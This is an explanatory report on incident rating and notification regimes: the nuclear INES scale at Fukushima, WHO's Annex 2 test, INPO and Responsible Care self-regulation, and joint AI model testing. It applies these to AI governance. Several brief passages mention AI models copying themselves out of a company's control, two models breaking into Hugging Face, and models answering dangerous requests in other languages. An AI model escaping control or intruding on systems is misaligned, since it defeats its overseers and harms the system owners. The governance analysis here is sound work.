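On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Over the next month, Japan rated the accident three times.

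| Date | Rating in force | Orders to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | None | Evacuate within 3 km |
| 12 March | 4 | Evacuate within 10 km, then 20 km |
| 15 March | 4 | Stay indoors between 20 and 30 km |
| 18 March | 5 | No change |
| 11 April | 5 | Plan to evacuate some areas beyond 20 km |
| 12 April | 7 | No change |

The government ordered the main evacuations before it had rated the accident or while the rating was Level 4. It announced the April plan the day before it raised the rating to Level 7, but based the plan on forecasts of how much radiation residents would receive over a year.

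Two Japanese government bodies estimated the release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent, about seven and thirteen times the minimum for Level 7. Most of it had escaped in March, so Level 5 was probably already too low when Japan announced it. Before Japan corrected the rating, France's nuclear regulator put the accident at Level 6 in mid-March, and on 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 km away.

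INES did not guide the response to Fukushima, and its designers never intended it to. The IAEA warns against using the scale to trigger emergency action. Under the IAEA manual, an early rating normally reflects what an accident has released so far, even if a much larger release may follow. Such a rating does not provide the forecast that people need when deciding whether to evacuate a town.

The scale also worked poorly for its real purpose, public communication. Fukushima and Chernobyl were both rated Level 7, the highest level, although the Japanese regulator estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material.

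### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). When officials learn of an outbreak or another threat to public health, they apply the four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
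3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. Smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza always require notification. Countries have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. These deadlines don't address slow detection. A government can meet both even if a village clinic takes three weeks to report a strange illness to the capital.

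Under the text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), WHO generally does not share the information in a notification with other countries until it declares an emergency, though there are exceptions. The notification corresponds to the private message in the butcher and baker experiment, and the declaration corresponds to the loudspeaker.

WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected country. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the regulations prescribe a further procedure. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue non-binding temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers.

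### An Ebola outbreak in 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Ituri province, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers had died within four days, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Ten days later, a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola, in eight of 13 blood samples. The table applies the four questions to the published facts and is not the Congolese government's own assessment.

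| Question | On 5 May | By 17 May |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? | Yes, with several deaths in a few days | Yes, since the virus had killed 30 to 50 per cent of patients in two earlier outbreaks |
| Unusual? | Yes, because nobody knew the cause | Debatable: the country's 17th Ebola outbreak, but a rare species |
| International spread? | Unclear without a diagnosis | Yes, because Uganda had confirmed imported cases |
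| Travel or trade restrictions? | Unclear | Likely, as in earlier Ebola outbreaks |

The first two answers were enough to require notification on 5 May, before anyone had identified the virus. The diagnosis made one answer less certain and two others clearer, but the outbreak met the two-question test throughout. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the fatality figures.

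The WHO Director-General declared an international emergency on 17 May (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*). WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported that by August Uganda had gone a month without a new case, while the epidemic in the Congo was still growing rapidly and spreading to new areas. In late November, WHO (2026) was calling for better security for the response there. The same alarm preceded rapid control in Uganda and months of growth in the Congo, but the comparison cannot measure what the declaration achieved, because Uganda began with a few imported cases and the Congo with an outbreak that had spread before anyone identified it.

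### How consistently officials answer

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues) examines whether national officials apply Annex 2 in the same way. The researchers sent short descriptions of ten fictional events to the offices responsible for notification in 193 countries, and 142 replied between November 2009 and January 2010. The events included arsenic in drinking water, a rise in dengue fever and a case of polio. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the researchers used the experts' answer as the standard if at least five agreed.

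| Experts' answer | Number of events | Median share of national offices that agreed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 5 | 82% | 76 to 91% |
| Do not notify | 4 | 51% | 42 to 60% |

The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. Even so, 78 per cent of the national offices would have notified WHO about it.

Officials therefore recognised most of the events the experts wanted reported, but did little better than chance on the others. They had particular trouble judging international spread. Excluding the polio case, the offices answered 36 questions about individual criteria and split almost evenly on ten of them, five of which concerned spread. The regulations do not make clear whether officials should judge this risk by how a disease usually behaves or by the circumstances of the outbreak.

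About 64 per cent of the offices also broke the rule that WHO must be notified when two criteria are met at least once, which affected 15 per cent of all their decisions. The experts followed the rule every time. Across the nine events to which it applied, the offices found at least two criteria met in 71 per cent of cases but would have notified WHO in only 66 per cent.

Practice may help offices agree with the experts. Agreement was higher among offices that used Annex 2 more often and among those in richer countries, but these two factors explained only 15 per cent of the variation. In the previous year, 69 per cent of offices had used the questions less than once a month or not at all.

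The survey measured what officials thought they should report, and they may have wanted to look cooperative. WHO also paid for the study and employed two of its five researchers. An earlier WHO audit found that the national offices were not yet a major source of early information. Since officials could usually recognise a serious event on paper, Haustein and colleagues concluded that the likely obstacles to reporting were weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and political or economic pressure.

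*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012) found an even stronger tendency towards false alarms. Annex 2 flagged 95.6 per cent of the events that were of international concern, but also 62 per cent of those that were not. Only 35.5 per cent of the events it flagged were of international concern. These figures imply that about 26 in every 100 events studied were of international concern, and that Annex 2 would flag 25 of them along with 46 of the other 74.

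According to both studies, this is acceptable as long as WHO receives few notifications. WHO can easily discard a false alarm, but the country that raised it may already have lost tourists and trade.

### COVID-19 and the lost month

WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January. Its Emergency Committee split on 22 and 23 January over whether to call the outbreak an international emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when WHO knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China.

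The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events at the request of WHO's member states, reported in May 2021. It concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, about a week before the declaration. The panel was more critical of what followed, calling February 2020 a lost month in which many governments waited to see how the disease would develop instead of trying to contain it.

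By then every government had received the warning, which was public. Some places with recent experience of dangerous coronaviruses, such as South Korea and Singapore, acted early. Others may have doubted the danger, feared the economic cost or assumed that their hospitals would cope. An earlier declaration would have helped only the governments that were ready to act on it.

Countries had already rewritten the regulations in 2005 after SARS, but *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024) points out that COVID-19 exposed weaknesses that SARS had revealed in 2003.

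### Why a country might stay silent

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch scientists then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished the country for detecting the variant quickly.

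A government that expects such treatment has a reason to delay. Let *B* be the value of the help it receives after reporting and *L* its loss if other countries close their borders. Let *q* be the probability of closures after a report, and *s* the probability that outsiders discover the outbreak and close their borders anyway. Reporting is worth *B* − *qL* and silence is worth −*sL*, so a government that considers only these effects will report if

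*B* > (*q* − *s*) × *L*.

Suppose *B* is 2, *L* is 5 and *q* is 0.9, so reporting is worth −2.5. If *s* is 0.3, silence is worth −1.5, so the government keeps quiet. If *s* is 0.6, silence is worth −3, so the government reports. These values are invented, but they show why detection from outside can make up for weak enforcement. For a nuclear accident on the scale of Chernobyl, *s* is close to 1 because instruments in other countries detect the fallout. The 2005 health regulations also raised *s* by allowing WHO to investigate reports from unofficial sources and ask governments to verify them.

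The fourth question in Annex 2 makes the conflict worse. As a country becomes more certain that others will restrict its travel or trade, its duty to notify becomes clearer, but it also expects to lose more by notifying.

### What changed in September 2025

Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's annex gives the main changes. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

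- it has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid and fair international action involving the whole of government and society

The Director-General considered this level for the 2026 Ebola outbreak and found in both May and August that the outbreak did not meet the criteria.

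Other amendments affect a country's reasons for reporting. If a government refuses WHO's help in assessing a serious event, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other countries when the size of the risk justifies it. The earlier wording was "may", so this change raises *s*. WHO must also help countries obtain vaccines, medicines and protective equipment once it has declared an emergency, which raises *B*. But the amendments set no penalty for countries that impose travel bans against WHO's advice, so *q* may stay as high as before.

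The United States rejected the amendments. HHS (2025), the US health department, said they would allow WHO to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. But the text lets the Director-General make recommendations, which governments can decline. A few other countries opted out, mainly over national sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental research body for developing countries.

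### A severity scale for AI

Mengesha suggests that AI governance could adapt both the nuclear scale and the health regulations. In this account, the nuclear scale gives institutions a shared vocabulary, so they need not argue about meanings during a crisis, and the health regulations create common knowledge by making countries report within a fixed time. The record supports only part of this. In 2011 governments shared the nuclear scale's terms but still disagreed about the accident's level and made their own evacuation decisions. A notification under the health regulations normally reaches only WHO, so it does not create common knowledge until there is a public announcement.

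Mengesha also raises the objection to copying these systems that AI harms often lack clear categories. A cyberattack might disable the safeguards in a biology laboratory, psychological harm can build up slowly among vulnerable users, and a model might copy itself out of a company's control without doing anything further. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) counts about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, but these totals combine security failures with privacy and transparency problems. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how much more dangerous AI has become.

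The categories for nuclear accidents were also not obvious at first. The scale originally covered only nuclear power plants, and its designers spent nearly two decades extending it to transport, hospitals and lost radioactive sources. They admit that using iodine-131 as the unit was somewhat arbitrary, but they could convert amounts of caesium into equivalent amounts of iodine because both expose people to radiation. Stolen passwords and psychological injuries have no comparable conversion, so putting them on one scale would require a political judgement about how much each matters.

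Near misses would be even harder to rate. A nuclear official rates one by asking how bad the accident could have become if every safeguard had failed, and how many safeguards remained. Both questions were hard to answer when two OpenAI models broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Experts disagree about the worst thing such a model could do, and the safeguards around a model may fail together, which separate reactor systems are designed to avoid. INES also excludes deliberate attacks and military uses, so an AI scale with the same limits would leave out much of the danger from misuse.

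Similar doubts apply to nuclear comparisons in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful when a policy does not transfer, because researchers can learn from the reason it fails.

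A duty to notify does not need a severity scale. Annex 2 covers viruses, poisoned water and contaminated wheat without rating them on a common scale. A version for AI could ask whether an event caused serious harm, whether the model's behaviour surprised its developer, and whether other companies' models might have the same fault. A yes to any two of these questions would require a report. A model's escape from a test without doing damage could qualify on the last two, even if nobody could agree how severe it was. Officials would probably raise many false alarms, as they do with Annex 2, so the body receiving the reports would need enough staff to sort them.

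AI developers would also be more tempted to stay silent. A model that misbehaves inside a company produces nothing like fallout for other countries' instruments to detect, so *s* may be close to zero. A developer that reports an incident could lose customers to a rival that has hidden a similar one. AI incident reporting rules would have to counter this by penalising silence, protecting those who report, or giving inspectors a way to discover incidents themselves.

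## Self-regulation in nuclear power and the chemical industry

Inspectors who look for hidden problems do not have to work for a government. After serious accidents, the American nuclear power and chemical industries each set up a programme to police themselves. Both had learned that the public tends to blame every company in an industry for an accident at one. The nuclear companies inspect and grade each other's plants, whereas the chemical companies at first assessed themselves.

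### How nuclear operators grade each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

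The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. There were then 26 utilities running 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years. About 20 people studied a plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then wrote their report. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for one visit. The team watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

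Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

| Grade | Share of sites, about 2011 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations at an industry dinner and lower insurance premiums |
| 2 | 40 to 50% | No special action |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15% | Closer attention from INPO; for a 4, the chief executive had to explain on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Attendance was mandatory, according to Claims Journal (2010). An executive with a failing plant therefore knew that all the others had heard the plant's grade. The others often offered to lend the plant experienced staff.

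The grades also affected insurance costs. Utilities insure their plants through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which charges less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried. In 2011 NEIL could read the grades only at INPO's office. It now receives copies of the evaluation reports, according to a section by INPO in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

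INPO's international counterpart is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The industry founded it after Chernobyl to share good practice and lessons, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre. American plants now alternate between a WANO review by 18 to 25 experts and a smaller INPO visit, which can involve as few as four people at a strong plant. INPO says complicated US export controls have reduced what it can share with WANO.

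### Peach Bottom and the regulator behind INPO

INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate, so it sent more inspectors, held meetings and wrote increasingly detailed letters. The plant kept running until the NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns, ordered it to shut down.

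Philadelphia Electric then submitted a plan to restart the plant. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. According to the oil spill commission, this was when other utilities recognised INPO's power. But the case also shows the limits of peer pressure, because INPO had warned the company for years without success before the regulator closed the plant.

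INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. If a member won't cooperate, INPO can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, it can suspend the company's membership.

### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

The industry's record improved after 1979. *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996) gives figures from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90 per cent from 1980 to 1995, when the typical plant could produce a record 82.6 per cent of its maximum output. These figures start after the accident, so they cannot show whether plants were already improving before INPO existed.

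In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the change, Rees considers INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' shared fate, since an accident at the worst plant could close the best one. Rees attributes much of the improvement to a professional community that developed and enforced its own standards of conduct.

At the same time, the Three Mile Island accident led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes. Operators also learned from one another. A relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, as similar valves had done elsewhere. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* suggests that the operators might simply have closed off the valve if they had known about those failures. Some of this learning is due to INPO, which circulates reports of such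 failures, but the NRC and equipment makers circulate them too.

Market reform can't explain the early gains, because American states didn't begin opening their electricity markets to competition until the late 1990s. It may explain some of the later gains, since a plant that sells power at market prices loses money whenever it stops. Even before the reforms, utilities had reasons other than the risk of a meltdown to prevent unplanned shutdowns.

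Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers have no comparison group for separating these causes. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a change in the NRC's rules. INPO's Jeff Place told the American Nuclear Society that the utilities deserve most of the credit. INPO's inspections and the Peach Bottom case make it likely that INPO had some effect, but nobody has measured its size.

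INPO has also missed serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the pressurised cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and on INPO's usual schedule its teams would have visited the plant more than once in that time. The NRC, which keeps inspectors permanently at each plant, also missed the corrosion.

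In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion, and in 2004 it issued *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Inspectors from similar plants understand the equipment, but they may also share the staff's idea of which leaks are normal.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies.

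The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices, but the codes did not say how much a company must achieve. For example, one code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could meet either by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistent violations but never did.

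Like INPO, Responsible Care relied on peer pressure. Executives of leading companies pressed other companies to follow the codes, but they could judge compliance only from those companies' own assessments. INPO's grades came from 20 people who had just spent two weeks at the plant, so a chief executive could not easily dispute them.

### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested Responsible Care with data on toxic chemical releases, which the government has required larger American factories to report publicly since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and its members owned about a third of the plants.

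A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, with the most dangerous counting 5,000 times as much per pound as the mildest. It then compared each plant's actual emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally release, so that a large pesticide factory was judged against similar factories rather than a small soap maker.

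The companies that joined polluted more than similar non-members, and after 1990 they improved more slowly relative to their part of the industry. In a second test, King and Lenox compared how quickly companies cut their total emissions before and after the programme began. After allowing for other differences, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members.

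The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Someone who compared only members' emissions before and after 1989 could easily have concluded that Responsible Care worked, although non-members were improving faster. Most of the evidence for INPO comes from similar before-and-after comparisons.

King and Lenox's results don't prove that the programme made members worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test could have missed a real effect. The study plausibly suggests that membership could do harm by making careless companies look like careful ones, which could protect them from the public pressure that would otherwise have forced them to improve.

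Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for companies choosing whether to join Responsible Care by looking for influences on that choice that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, a company that faces strict local rules in New Jersey has to clean up its plant there anyway, so joining costs it less, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The New Jersey rules do not themselves reduce pollution in Louisiana. The researchers could estimate the effect of membership by comparing plants whose owners had stronger or weaker outside reasons of this kind to join. The method fails if the company uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant, although the researchers' statistical checks found no sign of such a problem.

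Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with statistically similar plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so that increase would cancel three to four years of progress. The change between versions is a reason to doubt the exact figure, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

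The same two economists found more favourable results for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched each member's plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution code because an explosion, unlike routine emissions, destroys the owner's own plant and makes the news.

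### Outside certification

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced a major reform in 2002. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that the share of the programme's activities covered by laws and regulations had risen from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent in 2002. Following the original codes therefore no longer distinguished a company much from its competitors.

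From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors to examine their headquarters and a sample of their plants. Each had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that his research with Lenox directly helped to improve the programme, according to a federal report.

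Later studies found little sign that certification worked. In the final version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' emissions before and after the reform with those of non-members, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents.

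The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, but the standard set no limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass. This may explain the results. The auditors were more independent than the companies' own managers, but they were checking the same kind of loose commitment. Tighter laws may also have left less for certification to add.

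### Why the two programmes differed

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care after certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Teams from INPO and other utilities | The company itself | Outside auditors |
| What they check | How well the plant runs | Progress in adopting the codes | The management system |
| Result | A grade from 1 to 5 | A self-assessment | A certificate |
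| Who learns it | All chief executives and the insurer | The trade association | The public can see who is certified |
| Main pressure on poor performers | Peers, insurance premiums and the NRC | Peers | Peers and possible loss of the certificate |

Shared liability also gives nuclear utilities a reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, owners of other reactors must contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes an opinion newsletter on nuclear power, argues that the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other.

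Suppose a safety measure costs a utility $3 million a year and lowers the annual probability of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost that utility $2 billion, so the measure saves it an average of $2 million a year, less than it spends. But if the accident would also cost each of 25 other utilities $100 million, the measure saves them a total of $2.5 million a year. The industry as a whole gains, and the other utilities have reason to press for the measure. If the insurer cuts the first utility's annual premium by more than $1 million, that utility gains too.

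Routine pollution from a chemical plant gives other companies much less reason to intervene. One more dirty plant hardly changes the reputation of an industry with some 1,500 companies, and none of the others has to pay for the damage. But a disaster like Bhopal hurts them all, which may be another reason the programme did better on accidents than on emissions.

Nuclear utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. For INPO's first two decades, most did not compete for customers because regulators gave them local monopolies. Chemical companies do compete, and antitrust law limits how far they can punish one another through a trade association.

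The NRC's power to close a plant made INPO's warnings more serious. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet" and suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. They offer this as a hypothesis, because the two industries differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The evidence is also uneven, since researchers have compared Responsible Care members with non-members but have not been able to do the same for INPO.

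Keeping inspection separate from lobbying may also help. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, because doing so could damage its credibility. By contrast, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards for offshore drilling and lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The government had adopted many of these standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses.

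Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would probably damage them all. But they compete much more directly than the utilities did in the 1980s, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets. They would also have less reason to monitor each other unless a law or a joint insurer made them share the cost of an accident.

### What the public cannot check

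INPO shows its reports to very few people, and it removes the plant's name when it shares a lesson with the industry. Members must not pass reports to outsiders, and they try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. An operator can therefore admit a mistake to a visiting engineer without expecting it to come up in a newspaper or in court.

The disadvantage is that people who live near a plant graded 4 do not learn its grade. They have to rely on the NRC, which does its own inspections and publishes most of its findings. Without such a regulator, the public would have only the industry's assurance that its private system worked.

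Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge INPO's grading. In the NRC report, INPO states that the number of plants with low grades has fallen substantially. Plants may have improved, or INPO may have become more lenient, and outsiders cannot tell which without the individual grades and the reasoning behind them. By contrast, researchers could test Responsible Care's effect on emissions because the law required both members and non-members to publish their emissions data.

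A partial solution would be to keep interviews and technical details private but publish each grade after a few years, with enough data for researchers to check whether low-graded plants later had more accidents. Managers would be somewhat less candid, because they would know that the grade would eventually become public. Designers of AI oversight, including the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, face a similar choice. In their case, a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could also help people exploit them.

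## Joint AI tests by national AI institutes

Several governments test AI models, each with its own staff and methods. AI has no equivalent of the organisation that inspects every American nuclear plant and so lets operators compare their plants' grades. Since late 2024, the governments have run joint exercises to find out how closely their results agree and why they differ.

### How the network began and changed

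Government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US served as the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

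The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, joint testing, shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting tests, and including countries at all levels of development. Members planned to share results "as appropriate". Unlike governments under Mutual Acceptance of Data, they did not promise to accept one another's findings.

Political support was uncertain from the start. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) described doubts about the US institute's future and signs that the UK might not force developers to hand over models for testing. The US helped lead the first joint exercise but did not join the next two.

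In December 2025 the US centre hosted the network's members in San Diego. There the network took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics may also have played a part, since the American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, but the British announcement doesn't mention this.

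The members also have different purposes. British ministers present shared measurement as a way to build trust and so encourage people to adopt AI. The US takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

### Three teams test one model

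The first exercise took place in October and November 2024, just before the launch. Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and met weekly to compare their work. They used well-known tests on which such models already scored near the maximum, because they wanted to study joint testing more than the model. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

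| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had used the same eight examples. The teams then exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and different rules for picking out the final number. After they dealt with these differences, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

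The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. If the ± figures are standard errors, that gap is about twice its standard error of 0.8, so chance could explain it but probably doesn't. The British team did not use the same worked examples as the other two teams, which may explain the gap.

In the reading test, the model had to answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage contained no answer. The teams deliberately used different prompts. The Americans wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. The British and Singaporean teams gave only basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, a gap that reflected the different amounts of help given to the same model, not an error by either team. If a rule had required extra safeguards above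 a score of 80, only the American result would have triggered it.

The US team also tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team wrote its reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage.

### How competent teams reach different scores

Testers have to make several choices before they can score a model. They write the prompt, decide which tools the model may use and limit how much text it can produce. They also choose how many attempts it gets, how to count those attempts, and whether a program, a person or another model will grade the answers. Much of capability elicitation consists of adjusting these choices.

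In a hypothetical example, teams A and B test the same model on 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 30 of them, never solves another 30, and has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of the other 40 on any attempt. With one attempt at each task and nothing going wrong, it will solve 30 + 40 × 0.3 = 42 tasks on average.

Team A gives the model one attempt, but several things go wrong.

| What happens to team A | Tasks counted as solved |
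|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 42 |
| The test machine has no internet access, so the model can't download the files for five easy tasks | 37 |
| A tight limit on output cuts off four attempts that were about to succeed | 33 |
| The grading program doesn't recognise three correct answers | 30 |

Team B avoids these faults. It gives the model ten attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance that the model fails all ten attempts at one of the 40 uncertain tasks is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Team B therefore reports about 69 solved tasks (30 + 40 × 0.97).

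Of the 39-point gap between the teams, 12 points come from team A's faults and 27 from the way team B counts attempts. The teams can remove the 12 points by comparing their records, as Singapore and the US did with the maths test. How they should count attempts depends on what they want to know. Team B's measure is closer to the situation of a criminal who can try ten times and see whether the attack has worked. The average of 42 is more useful to a company that needs the model to succeed the first time.

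If team B improved the prompt until the model had a 50 per cent chance of solving each uncertain task, the average for a single attempt would rise from 42 to 50. The score for ten attempts would rise only from 69 to 70, because the model could already solve almost every task within its ability when given ten attempts.

### Ten languages and one judge

Models may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. Singapore led an exercise on this problem in February 2025 with Japan and the UK. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

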